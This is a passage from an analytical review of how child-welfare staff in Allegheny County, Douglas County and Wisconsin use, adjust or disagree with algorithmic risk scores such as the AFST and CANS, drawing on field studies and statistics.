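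An example with invented numbers shows why a worker might sensibly ignore a high score on one referral and welcome it on the next. Suppose a supervisor sends an investigator whenever the chance that a child is in danger now is above 10%. Suppose also that a high score multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, because children in families at long-term risk are somewhat more likely to be in danger now. The odds are the chance that the child is in danger divided by the chance that the child isn't.

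Truancy, with a 2% chance of danger: 0.02 ÷ 0.98 × 1.5 ≈ 0.031, or a 3% chance

Physical discipline, with a 9% chance: 0.09 ÷ 0.91 × 1.5 ≈ 0.148, or a 13% chance

The score changes only the second decision, although the supervisor treats it as equally good evidence in both. Staff described using the score in much this way. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said it helped when they were unsure. S2 gave physical discipline as an example of a referral that isn't "straightforward", and C6 found the score most useful when "on the fence".

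Staff generally disregarded middling scores, between about 10 and 14, and C5 said supervisors complained about these "yellow reports". A middling score barely changes the odds, so it doesn't help an undecided supervisor decide.

C6, who objected most sharply to predicting removals, also used the score as a check on personal bias. When a caller reported a dirty house, C6 wasn't always sure whether the concern was about safety or was "just a value or moral judgment", and gave the score more weight in such cases. This is a reasonable use, but C1, C2 and S2 thought the tool tended to give higher scores to families from disadvantaged racial and economic backgrounds. If they were right, a screener who relies on the score to correct a personal bias may make decisions that are biased against those families.

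### Ten ideas for a better screen

For the design interviews, the researchers showed 12 screeners and supervisors a series of possible changes to the tool. They brought three ideas to the first visit and added seven for the second, some of which came from the staff. Three of the ten were meant to start a conversation, so the researchers didn't ask whether staff found them useful. Staff responded to the other seven as follows:

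| Idea | Response |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove factors and see the score change | All 8 who saw it expected it to help |
| List what the tool used and what it left out | 6 of 8 found it helpful |
| Point out factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 found it at least somewhat useful, 2 did not, 1 was unsure |
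| Show workers the outcomes of their own past decisions | 4 of 6 found it at least somewhat helpful, 2 did not |
| Flag an unusual case and explain why it is unusual | Better received than the curve below |
| Draw a curve showing the range of likely scores | Opinions varied, and most found the sketch unhelpful |

The most popular idea, first suggested by C3, was to make the reruns an official feature. The researchers had intended it partly as a way to learn how the tool behaves, but staff wanted to use it to correct the score. They talked about removing relatives who had died or no longer had any part in the child's life. S1 wanted to account for a father who went to jail ten years ago and is "now a productive citizen".

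The county had feared giving workers this power, and some staff shared the concern. C3 and C7 wondered at first whether they knew enough to make such changes, or would make them in a biased way. They proposed showing the supervisor both the original score and the adjusted one. S2, a supervisor, suggested that anyone who changed a score should have to explain the change in writing. This is surprising because staff found the existing override explanations tedious. The difference may be that the new explanation would accompany a change the worker had actually made to the score.

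Lists of factors appealed to workers for several reasons. S2 thought a list would help justify going against a score if the top factors had little to do with the case. C7 wanted only the surprising factors, since screeners have already read the file by the time they run the tool. But a bare list wouldn't be enough. C2 saw a sample line saying that this was the mother's fourth referral and asked what was in the report, because all four referrals might concern the same incident or come from someone with a grudge.

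The curve failed because it showed uncertainty in the statistical sense, as how far the outcome might vary from the single score. C1 took it to show how well founded the past reports were. S1 and S3 said they would ignore the curve and read off the peak, and C5 expected to end up "even more confused". Staff think of uncertainty as missing or doubtful information, so the unusual-case warning made more sense to them. C7 recalled a child with serious behavioural health problems and a low score. Another county had provided the services, so Allegheny's software had no record of them. S3 still saw little need for the warning, since a supervisor can spot a missing perpetrator by reading the referral.

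S3 objected bluntly to the sketch that showed similar past cases. "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." C7 feared that people would assume similar families always end up the same way. Their objection also applies to any statistical risk score, because the score is based on what happened to other families with comparable records. Others welcomed the idea of seeing similar cases, and C1 thought past outcomes would help back up a recommendation.

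Staff were divided over feedback on their past decisions, partly because of what managers might do with it. S1 said that once a referral leaves the call centre, "I'm done with it". C2 kept a private list of cases to look up, out of curiosity. Both S1 and C2 feared that managers would use the feedback for surveillance, though the researchers had asked them to imagine that nobody else would see it. C7 wanted a contest for best worker. Staff also disagreed about what would count as a good outcome. S2 suggested looking only 90 days ahead, since later events have less and less to do with the screening decision. C7 pointed out that removing a child, usually the "harshest thing" the agency does, can be the right result in a severe case.

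These reactions to sketches came from a dozen people in one office, most of whom saw only some of the ideas. They show what staff thought was missing, but not whether any of the changes would improve decisions. Working versions of such displays exist elsewhere. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) reports on a visual tool that helps child welfare specialists understand a model's predictions.

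### Does owning a decision require understanding the score?

A screener often doesn't need to understand the model for a recommendation to be their own. For example, they might recommend closing a referral because the caller is plainly feuding with a neighbour, without considering the score. Understanding matters when the score makes the difference, as it did for S3 with the "iffy" referrals.

In those cases a worker at least needs to know what the score predicts. A supervisor who takes a 19 to mean that a child is in danger tonight, and sends someone for that reason, is acting on a belief the score doesn't support. S2 worried that screeners might read the word "risk" this way, although some clearly knew it didn't mean that.

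Knowing what went into a particular score also helps workers notice when it counts a father who has no contact with the child, or a record that belongs to someone else. C6 asked for just "the top three things", and thought they would make the tool feel "collaborative versus telling me what to do".

Knowing all 126 weights matters much less. People sensibly rely on weather forecasts they can't explain because they find out the next day whether it rained. Allegheny's staff had no explanation of the score, and they had little or no opportunity to learn how their decisions turned out, so they couldn't judge it by its track record either. Regular reports on outcomes could partly replace an explanation if people like S1 and C2 could trust managers not to use the reports against them.

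Explanations can also lead people to rely too much on a prediction. Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened even when the prediction contained large errors that people might otherwise have noticed. A supervisor who reads three plausible reasons for a score of 19 may adopt them. The decision would then feel more like the supervisor's own, because they agreed with it and could easily defend it, even though their independent judgment had played a smaller part in it.

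A list of reasons for the score could have helped S2 tell caseworkers more about why they were visiting a family, but it would not have removed the pressure to follow high scores. S2 would still have expected trouble for closing the referral. Veale argues that staff need "the confidence and support" to disagree with a score, and that any study of their disagreements should avoid seeming to blame them.

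The county could test whether explanations help or mislead staff by giving them old referrals, some with a planted error, such as a stranger's jail record under the father's name. Half the staff would see only the score, and half would also see the main reasons for it. If explanations help, the second group should reject more of the faulty scores without rejecting more of the sound ones.

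## Scores that caseworkers fill in themselves

Allegheny County told its hotline staff little about how the AFST works, partly because it feared they would steer it towards the score they wanted. Wisconsin publishes the formulas for one of its child welfare tools, and caseworkers supply the ratings themselves. Some of them have learned to steer that tool towards the score they want.

Caseworkers use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) tool after a child has been placed away from home, to work out what care the child needs and how much to pay the foster parents. A caseworker who dislikes the result can change a rating to get a different result. This gives caseworkers an influence that nobody at Allegheny's hotline has, but the file may no longer show what the caseworker really thought.

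### From a rating to a placement and a payment

Wisconsin's caseworkers complete CANS within 30 days of most placements and every six months after that, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *CANS Desk Guide* (2023). They rate the child's needs from 0 to 3 on items such as trauma, school and behaviour. A 1 means the problem needs watching, and a 2 or 3 means it needs action. State software then produces a recommended level of need, a decision on whether the child should see a mental health professional, and a supplement to the foster parents' pay.

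The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Child/Youth Assessed Level of Need* sets out the first formula. A child aged five or over reaches level 3 by meeting two conditions:

- a rating of 2 or 3 on at least one of 13 emotional and behavioural needs, such as anxiety or depression
- a high enough rating on at least one item from a second list, such as a 2 for bullying or a 3 for communication

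Suppose a caseworker rates a ten-year-old boy 2 for anxiety, 1 for bullying and 0 for everything else. Small changes to these ratings have large effects:

| Anxiety | Bullying | Fire setting | Level of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The recommendation is an ordinary foster home at level 1 or 2, a home certified for "moderate treatment" at level 3, and one certified for "specialized treatment" at level 4. The last step is odd, because a 1 for fire setting only means that adults should watch the child.

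The same change can also raise the payment. The software counts the 2s and 3s on certain items and multiplies the total by a fixed amount. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026) gives a basic rate of $495 a month for a child of this boy's age in a foster home certified above the lowest level. If anxiety and bullying both count towards the supplement, at an invented $50 each, then:

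Bullying rated 1: $495 + $50 = $545 a month

Bullying rated 2: $495 + $100 = $595 a month

A caseworker could honestly hesitate between a 1 and a 2 for a boy who sometimes pushes other children. His foster parents have a financial reason to hope for the 2, because a higher level of need may increase their payment.

### Fieldwork in a Wisconsin agency

In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied how this works in practice at a private agency that the state pays to look after about 1,300 children from 900 families. Between August 2019 and March 2020, one of the researchers sat in on 55 case meetings and interviewed 20 staff. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* extends the fieldwork to two years and 80 meetings. Its interviewees are almost certainly the same 20 people, since their jobs and years of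 experience match those in the first paper.

Seventeen of the 20 interviewees thought of CANS as the "rate-setting tool", although its designers meant it to help people talk about a child's needs and plan care. When foster parents objected to a payment, caseworkers raised the ratings until the software produced a higher amount. Ten said that new caseworkers learned to do this from colleagues and experience.

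Staff had several reasons. Good foster homes were scarce, and a child who loses one may have to move again, which tends to make behaviour problems worse. Staff also thought the basic payment was too low. The state acknowledges in its guide to the rates that raising a child costs more than the basic payment covers.

Some foster parents pushed for higher payments. One supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and treated that as their standard rate. Another said that case managers and even supervisors were being "pressured into scoring children higher". These workers changed the scores to meet foster parents' demands. Their position is close to that of S2, the Allegheny supervisor who investigated families against their own judgment, except that the pressure came from outside the agency.

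Other adjustments came from the worker's knowledge of the child. A permanency consultant, who helps get children into lasting homes, described a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays. One of the foster parents then had to quit work to care for the child full time. CANS ratings normally cover only the past 30 days, so staff raised them before the holidays.

Inflated ratings led to children getting therapy they didn't need, which an underfunded system had to pay for. They also made the agency's records unreliable evidence of the children's mental health. Data specialists showed the researchers cases in which payments kept rising, although policymakers had expected good care to bring them down. One case manager said that colleagues did CANS "just to get it done", with little attention to the child's needs.

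Completing a CANS assessment properly takes time. A caseworker is supposed to talk to teachers and others who know the child, but with about 20 cases each, many spoke only to the foster parents. Two data specialists said that caseworkers' annual performance reviews took account of whether they finished CANS on time. A caseworker could therefore do well in a review by finishing on time after speaking only to the foster parents, whose pay depended on the assessment. Negotiating the rate and reworking the ratings, which *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* calls "repair work", then took more time.

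These accounts are good evidence that staff widely knew about the practice, but they don't show how common it was, because the researchers didn't count altered ratings. Only two of the interviewees were case managers, while eight were supervisors, so much of the testimony describes what other people did. Some of the first paper's figures also conflict. It reports 17 of 20 as 75% in one place and, correctly, as 85% in another.

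### A tool that nobody gamed

The same staff liked another tool that they filled in themselves. The agency developed 7ei, short for "seven essential ingredients", to help teams discuss how trauma affects a child. The team scores the child and the child's carers in seven areas, such as relationships and the ability to manage emotions, and tracks the scores over time. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees appreciated the open discussion. Saxena and colleagues report no manipulation of the scores.

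The agency's leaders had chosen not to combine the seven scores into one number, because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single measure. The scores also didn't set anyone's pay. This suggests that the trouble with CANS came largely from its use to set payments, and that workers don't distort ratings merely because they can. The comparison is imperfect, though, because teams scored 7ei together, with a trained member leading the meeting, and staff may have judged their own agency's tool more kindly than one the state imposed.

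Money and workload can also affect ratings even when nobody means to falsify them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites an earlier study in which therapists completing CANS found more mental health needs than caseworkers did. Therapists are trained to spot these needs, but they are also paid to treat them. A caseworker who records a need has to find a provider and arrange the appointments.

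### What the state's rules allow

Wisconsin's current guidance would permit some of what the staff described as manipulation. The desk guide calls the 30-day window "arbitrary" and lets workers include earlier information when that is in the child's best interest. The department's *Child And Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) Tool Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) recommends adding a note explaining why. A caseworker could presumably raise the ratings of the child who falls ill every winter and cite previous years in the note.

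The guidance also partly addresses the complaint that good foster parents lose money under CANS. Staff said that when foster parents helped a child settle, the ratings and the payment fell. Under the guidance, a worker should keep the rating high if the behaviour would return without the foster parents' efforts. The payment should fall only after a lasting improvement, although foster parents may still resent a cut that results from their success.

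The staff's account and the state's differ most on placement. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said they had to follow the placement CANS recommended. The desk guide says that the level of need "does not prescribe a placement", and a child at level 4 may live in a level 2 foster home if the caseworker documents the services that will support it.

That exception is harder to use when the services don't exist. Staff told the researchers that CANS might recommend a residential centre with no openings, so they altered the ratings and sent the child to a poorly equipped group home or foster home. The altered ratings made the child's needs appear to match the home, hiding a shortage that an honest request for an exception would have shown the state.

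Caseworkers can also ask openly for more money. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Foster Care Rate* (2021) describes an "exceptional" payment, for which the worker selects a category and sometimes writes a justification. Foster parents can ask for a new rate at any time and appeal if they still disagree.

All of this guidance came after the first round of fieldwork, so the rules may have been less clear when staff gave their accounts. Staff may also have known the rules but found the open route too slow to save a placement.

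### Checklists completed after the decision

Workers have long found ways around risk tools that they fill in themselves. In Queensland, Australia, Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys found that child protection workers often completed Structured Decision Making tools after they had made the decision. A worker who does this can choose answers that support the decision. Emily Bosk's research on these tools in the United States describes overrides that needed a supervisor's approval. Where an override needs approval, changing an answer is less trouble.

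A form from the South Australia Department for Child Protection shows how an override rule can encourage this. Some circumstances, such as a non-accidental injury to a child under three, automatically make the family's risk level high. Otherwise, the worker can raise the level by one step, with a reason and a supervisor's approval, but the form offers no equivalent way to lower it. A worker who thinks the level is too high can argue with the supervisor or reconsider the answers.

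Even without any deliberate adjustment, a completed form can be a poor record of what the worker thought. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared two records of the same investigations in Washington State. One was the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, on which caseworkers rated risks from 0 to 5. The other was the caseworkers' written notes, which researchers on an earlier project had coded for some 2,000 cases. The two often disagreed:

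| Risk | Of cases where the notes described it, share the form marked "no risk" | Of cases where the notes ruled it out, share the form rated moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The researchers warn that these percentages don't measure the form's accuracy. The same caseworker usually wrote both records, perhaps at different times, and both could be reasonable. For example, a worker might give a high rating because someone had sexually abused a child, then write in the notes that the child was no longer at risk because the mother had acted to protect them. Someone who saw only the rating would miss that conclusion.

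The ratings also included the caseworker's impressions of the parents. The parent's cooperation with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating, and each step towards poorer cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by about 1.5. A parent may refuse to cooperate because the caseworker handled the first visit badly, but the form would record the refusal as a fact about the parent. The caseworker would then have influenced the score unintentionally, and may still believe it is an independent check.

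Research from other countries offers less evidence about this kind of adjustment. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work*, Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 British social work professionals, all of whom opposed algorithmic decision systems. They were much keener on software that would reduce their paperwork. But only five were frontline workers, and four of those had little experience of AI in their jobs.

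### Owning the result or hiding it

Suppose the ten-year-old's foster parents say they can't keep him without more money. His caseworker thinks his bullying is mild and deserves a 1, but that moving him would be a disaster. The caseworker can keep the rating at 1 and request an exceptional payment, or quietly enter a 2.

Entering the 2 may save the placement, but the boy's file will then describe him as a bully who needs help. His next foster parents may read it, and he may be sent to a service he doesn't need. In six months the caseworker will have to repeat the false rating or see the payment fall. If researchers later use the ratings to build a predictive model, as they have with other assessments of this kind, the false rating will be part of their data. The open request avoids these problems, but the file may still be inaccurate, because the original ratings may have come from a hurried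 conversation with the foster parents.

One programme director at the Wisconsin agency defended the adjustments. "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm," the director said, arguing that government policy is contradictory and that the agency exists to make it work for people. Lipsky's street-level workers would recognise the argument. It is a reasonable defence of departing from a formula that produces a bad result, but a much weaker defence of concealing the departure. If caseworkers across the state raise ratings because the basic payment is too low, officials will see records of increasingly troubled children. They would be more likely to notice the low payment if they received many requests for exceptional payments instead.

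Supervisors discussed the adjustments freely with the researchers, so they weren't much of a secret inside the agency. This makes caseworkers somewhat answerable, because a supervisor who knows about an adjustment can object to it. But under the state's guidance, supervisors approve the assessment and can't change the ratings, and people outside the agency see less. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Uniform Foster Care Rate Setting* (2026), the form that summarises the payment, has signature lines for the foster parents, the caseworker and the official who sets the rate. It shows the total from CANS but not the ratings behind it. The caseworker can sign for the payment and still tell anyone who questions it that the software calculated the amount.

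The best defence of quietly adjusting the score is that an open request can fail. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the boy loses his home, and an accurate file may matter little to him. This defence is stronger where agencies rarely grant such requests or are slow to do so. A caseworker who asked and was refused has a better excuse than one who never asked.

One test of whether an adjustment is the worker's own is whether the worker could write the real reason in the notes. A worker could comfortably write "Raised because the illness returns every December", and that decision is plainly the worker's. It would be embarrassing to write "Raised because the foster parents got $1,500 for their last child", because the decision was largely the foster parents'. The boy's caseworker falls between these two cases. The decision has two of the main marks of ownership, since the caseworker's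 judgment settled the outcome and the caseworker believes in it. But the caseworker has authority to rate the boy's behaviour, not to choose the payment, and has avoided having to answer for choosing it.

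## What workers do when they disagree with the score

A Wisconsin caseworker who dislikes a CANS result can change a rating. Staff in Allegheny and Douglas counties can't change their scores, so a worker who thinks one is wrong must either go along with it or decide against it. Those who decide against it usually say they have information about the family that the software didn't use.

### What the software can't know

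Workers who disagree with the score often have context that it lacks. An Allegheny screener has spoken to the caller and knows how they are connected to the child and why they might be calling. The software receives only the category of the allegation. A category such as "Parent/Child Conflict" can mean a teenager shouting at her mother or something much worse. The staff whom Kawakami and colleagues observed wanted more context before worrying about that category, but they treated drug or alcohol abuse by a caregiver as a strong warning in itself.

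Repeated calls about a family are another common reason workers distrust a high score. Past referrals raise the score, but some are "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody battle keep calling the hotline about each other. C2, a screener, said that after enough of these calls the score will be high enough to favour an investigation, whatever the latest call is about. Staff thought other repeated calls came from people who had misunderstood a family from a different culture.

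A caller's motive doesn't show whether a child is safe. A father who wants custody may call out of spite and still be telling the truth about what happens at the mother's house. A screener who has dismissed several such calls may dismiss the next one too quickly, and a high score is then a useful reminder to review it carefully.

The jailed father whom C7 described is a clearer case, because he had no contact with the child and his records still seemed to push the score up. Even here, a worker can correct too much. Suppose that a child whose father has a serious record has a 20% chance of removal if the father is around and an 8% chance if he isn't, and that the two situations are equally common. (All these numbers are invented.) A model with no data on contact would give every such child the average:

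(20% + 8%) ÷ 2 = 14%

A screener who knows that the father is no longer involved with the family should lower the 14% estimate to 8%. If children whose fathers have no record face a 5% chance, lowering the estimate to 5% would go slightly too far, because this father's record may still be evidence about the family's circumstances, and he may come back.

Screeners don't always know enough to make this correction. C8 imagined a boy whose father "hasn't seen little Deon since he was 3", and said screeners know this about some families but not others. Two families could have the same inflated score, and staff might discount it for only one because only one caller mentioned the father.

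### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

The Douglas County transcripts are the best record of workers disagreeing with a score in real time. The county videotaped 52 team meetings soon after it introduced the score, and 41 of the recordings were usable. Eiermann and colleagues sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes twice and resolved the differences. They could tell speakers apart within a meeting, for example by their clothing, but couldn't track them across meetings, so a few sceptics may account for much of the criticism.

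Every caseworker on the teams had three hours of training. They were taught that the score was based on past referrals and public benefits records, not the current referral, and that it didn't require them to take any specific action. But some caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials, and some didn't know which records the score used. One caseworker could say only that a high score meant "there's a lot of risk factors".

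Teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral. They looked up the family's history, read the report, discussed it and made a first assessment. Teams with access to the score opened it only after that. Most referrals were hard to judge, often because the caller had left out something important, the parents were divorcing, or the family's history was so long that the team struggled to see which parts mattered.

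When the score matched the team's view, caseworkers said it "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and moved on. One explained, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite […] you're good." The researchers found no instance of a caseworker questioning a matching score.

Middling scores annoyed workers. One team couldn't decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation, so they opened the score and found an 8, which a member said was "probably about how we're feeling". Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third called such scores "useless". The display also showed removal rates, and a team could have agreed to investigate any child whose rate was above, say, 10%, but nobody in the transcripts discussed the rates. According to *Better Together?*, teams in another Colorado county also talked only about the number from 1 to 20.

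When a team disagreed with a score, they talked for longer, usually about what was wrong with the score. Caseworkers liked to guess the score before they saw it, and they consistently expected a long family history to produce a high one. In one meeting, somebody guessed 8, heard that the family's history was "not too bad", and decided to "stick with 8".

Caseworkers often complained that the score gave too much weight to the past. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns. A caseworker thought another score was too low because the family's trouble had started recently, perhaps with a divorce. Teams also suspected that the model gave too much weight to particular facts. When a report mentioned alcohol abuse by parents who had been sober for two weeks, workers attributed the high score to "the alcohol".

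Other objections concerned circumstances that no database records. One team thought a score was too high because it counted allegations against a biological parent the child didn't stay with overnight, when the adult in the home was a new step-parent. A neglect referral scored 19, but the team closed it after a caseworker pointed out that nobody had described the child as malnourished, that he had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and that he had eventually made it home from school.

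The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and both moved towards investigation. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take their doubts about the child's lacerations more seriously. The score contained no information about the lacerations, but it made the team less willing to give the parents the benefit of the doubt. In the other, a team was closing a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable", and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral to suggest combining the two.

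Pressure from supervisors was rare, but one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a referral "because of the score", although the score was officially only advice. Otherwise, caseworkers didn't seem to see the score as a threat to their authority. They used it as directed, mostly kept their own view, and didn't campaign against its use.

A statistical test found no significant link between the scores and the decisions. In a logistic regression, each extra point on the score changed the log of the odds of an investigation by −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 (p = 0.72). But with so few referrals, the estimate is imprecise. The usual 95% range runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. For two families ten points apart, that gives:

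Lowest plausible ratio of the odds: e<sup>−0.98</sup> ≈ 0.4

Highest plausible ratio of the odds: e<sup>0.58</sup> ≈ 1.8

The test could have missed a difference as large as 1.8 times the odds of investigation for a family with a score of 15 compared with a family with a score of 5. The two changed decisions are better evidence that the score rarely changed workers' minds. Such changes were slightly more common than "two in 207" suggests, because only some of the 207 referrals went to teams that could see a score.

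These findings all come from one county in the early days of its tool. The county has since updated the model and now investigates a smaller share of referrals, and its teams moved their meetings online during the pandemic. The caseworkers also knew they were on camera. "This is why they're watching us," one told a colleague. The researchers doubt that this made the caseworkers guarded, since they chatted freely about their personal interests. But caseworkers who know that researchers are studying a new tool may still want to appear to think for themselves.

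### When the screen showed the wrong score

Disagreement is most useful if workers disagree more often when the score is wrong. It would be unethical to test this by showing staff false scores for real families, but a software fault in Allegheny County did so by accident. Until February 2019, the system often returned a zero where it should have returned a count of past events or a "yes". Most of the wrong scores were too low, and screeners didn't know about the fault.

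*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores that staff saw with the scores the model would have produced from the right data. After leaving out referrals with no score, those that the law required staff to investigate and those tied to open investigations, the researchers had 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. That period begins before the tool's launch, so they could see how decisions had changed. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the rest allowed these comparisons:

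| What staff saw | Share they investigated |
|---|---|
| A "mandatory" flag, whether right or wrong | 66% |
| A "mandatory" flag that should not have been there | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | Around 30% |

Staff were about twice as likely to investigate a family whose displayed score was too low as other families with similar displayed scores. If they had simply followed the screen, the last two rows would match. Among families who should have had the flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

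Staff could have produced this result without noticing the errors. A screener might read about a family's many past referrals in the county's records and recommend an investigation without giving much thought to the displayed score of 12. Because the records were correct even when the score wasn't, the recommendation would be closer to the correct score than to the displayed one. The result is therefore good evidence that staff's own reading of the records influenced the outcome, but weaker evidence that they could tell a bad score from a good one. The data also can't show whether the screener or the supervisor was responsible.

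Staff were much worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated fewer of the families with inflated scores only at the top of the scale, and even there they followed more than half of the mistaken flags. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. The researchers mention a study that found the opposite tendency in Maryland judges, who tended to accept miscalculated sentence recommendations when the error was lenient and discount them when it was harsh. Hotline staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

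The gap between the two kinds of error may overstate how well staff spotted wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores later, and they say that information about the adults on a referral can change in the meantime, for instance when the agency identifies a different perpetrator. Such changes are likely during an investigation. If investigating a family tends to add information that raises its recalculated score, some of the low scores that staff appeared to recognize as wrong may have been correct at the time. The researchers think such changes mattered much less than the software fault.

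The outcomes of the investigations give the staff some support. When staff had investigated a family despite a score of 11 to 15 that was too low, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases, compared with 15% for other investigated families with scores in that range. The caseworkers who decided whether to offer services couldn't see the score, though they could see much of the family history behind it.

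Staff did take some account of the tool. They investigated 58% of the referrals that warranted the flag before the launch and 71% afterwards. That increase is hard to reconcile with the finding that such families fared the same whether or not the flag appeared. Using the tool may have led staff to take family history more seriously in general, including when the score was wrong. Or the later changes to the records may have hidden a real effect of the flag.

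### Why newer screeners stayed closer to the score

The researchers who studied the fault wondered whether staff had coped because they learned the job without a score. Newer colleagues, who had always had one, might find it harder to manage without it.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to the end of 2019. They divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300. The other 49, mostly temporary staff, together handled about a quarter of the referrals. Average risk scores were almost the same in all three groups, so by that measure no group had noticeably riskier families.

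After adjusting for the type of allegation, the supervisor, the month and other details, the researchers estimated how much each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation. It was 0.78 percentage points for referrals handled by senior screeners and 1.09 for those handled by junior ones. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that adds up to:

Senior screeners: 19 × 0.78 ≈ 15 percentage points

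Junior screeners: 19 × 1.09 ≈ 21 percentage points

Junior screeners' referrals followed the score somewhat more closely than senior screeners' did. The two groups differed most over low scores. The estimates imply that a family with a score of 1 was about ten percentage points more likely to be investigated if a senior screener took the call, while for a family with a score of 20 the gap was about four points. So when senior screeners departed from the score, it was often to investigate families that the software rated low risk.

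Senior screeners may have followed the score less closely because they had learned to judge a family from the records alone and saw less need for a score. Cheng and Chouldechova favour a similar explanation but call it a hypothesis. It doesn't easily explain why temporary staff's referrals followed the score no more closely than senior screeners' did. Perhaps the temporary staff used the tool too rarely to come to rely on it.

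Supervisors may also be part of the explanation. They told the researchers that they sometimes gave complicated cases to experienced screeners, and the score may be less helpful in those cases. They may also trust experienced screeners more. If a screener with ten years' experience says a low-scoring family needs a visit, a supervisor may be more willing to agree than if someone hired last spring says so. The newer screener might disagree with the score just as often but have less influence on the decision.

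Experience made no clear difference to how staff handled the software fault. When a score was too low and carried no flag, an investigation became about 14 percentage points more likely with a senior screener, 15 with a junior one and 14 with temporary staff. Workers who had never done the job without a score compensated for its errors about as well as those who had, and all of them had access to the correct records.

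None of this shows which group made better decisions, because the researchers had no good measure of whether children were maltreated. Senior screeners may have spotted dangers that the software missed, or they may have had a lower threshold for sending someone to investigate.

### Good reasons or a decision defended

A caseworker who closes a referral with a score of 19 may know something that matters more than the score, or may have already decided and be looking for a reason not to reconsider. The two can look the same to an observer, and even the caseworker may not know which is true.

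The Douglas County teams complained that middling scores didn't help and found fault with scores that contradicted them, but the researchers never saw them question a score that agreed with them. Yet a score that counts the wrong parent is unreliable whether or not it agrees with the team. A team that wanted to investigate the family with the new step-parent would probably have seen the high score, said that it made sense and moved on. Some of this is efficiency, since a team with five referrals to get through is unlikely to examine a score that changes nothing. But it means that teams raised faults in the score only when doing so helped them keep their decision.

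Some caseworkers explained the scores incorrectly. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas County model doesn't use criminal records. One said a family would have scored a 1 without its "priors", which in that case were criminal.

A worker can misunderstand the software and still make a good decision. The same caseworker wanted an investigation because a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother, and correctly said that the model didn't factor in the injury. The team had this reason before anyone opened the score. The theory about priors came afterwards, to explain why the number looked odd. An assessment of whether workers disagree sensibly should therefore give more weight to their reasons for the decision than to their guesses about how the model works.

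*Better Together?* found almost no relationship between scores and decisions in the other Colorado county, even for families whose scores the teams never saw. This doesn't show that the teams decided badly, because what the caller says today and what the law requires often matter more than a family's history. In the previous year, the agency had also investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, for whom another investigation might add little.

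That trial also offers the best evidence on whether workers close the right high-scoring referrals. The researchers tracked later harm among children whom the teams had screened out, for whom the agency had done little or nothing. They measured harm with an index of six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries and for illnesses that proper care might have prevented. When teams couldn't see the score, screened-out children who would have scored 20 later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see it, the figure was 0.1. Teams with the score were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children, but they were better at choosing which ones to screen out.

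This is hard to explain if workers who saw a 20 and closed the referral were just being stubborn. The result is fragile, because few children score 20 and the difference had a p-value of 0.07. There was also an improvement across all 3,266 screened-out children, but it was much smaller, at 0.06 standard deviations, and only marginally significant.

The teams' notes suggest how seeing a score could help people disagree with it more wisely. When a score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". A high score may have prompted teams to ask what had changed since the last referral. If nothing had, the team could close the case with a better reason than it would have had without the score.

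A team that has read the report carefully can also form a view on good evidence and then defend it stubbornly, sometimes with poor arguments about the software. Its members will feel that the decision is theirs whether they are reasoning well or being stubborn. Explaining away a score of 19 may even strengthen that feeling, because they have now heard the case against their decision and believe they have answered it. So an agency can learn very little from the strength of that feeling about whether a disagreement was sound.

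### Seeing the score before or after forming a view

In Douglas County, teams opened the score after they had reached a first assessment, and they almost never changed their minds. In the other Colorado county, someone read the caller's allegation aloud, and then a supervisor usually looked up the score before the team deliberated. These teams had no first decision to change, but their discussions and their choices of families both shifted when a score was available.

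Comparing the counties can't show whether a score helps more when people see it early, before they have a position to defend, because the counties used different models and the studies measured different things. The Douglas County researchers counted visible changes of mind, so they would miss cases where a team kept its decision but had better reasons for it.

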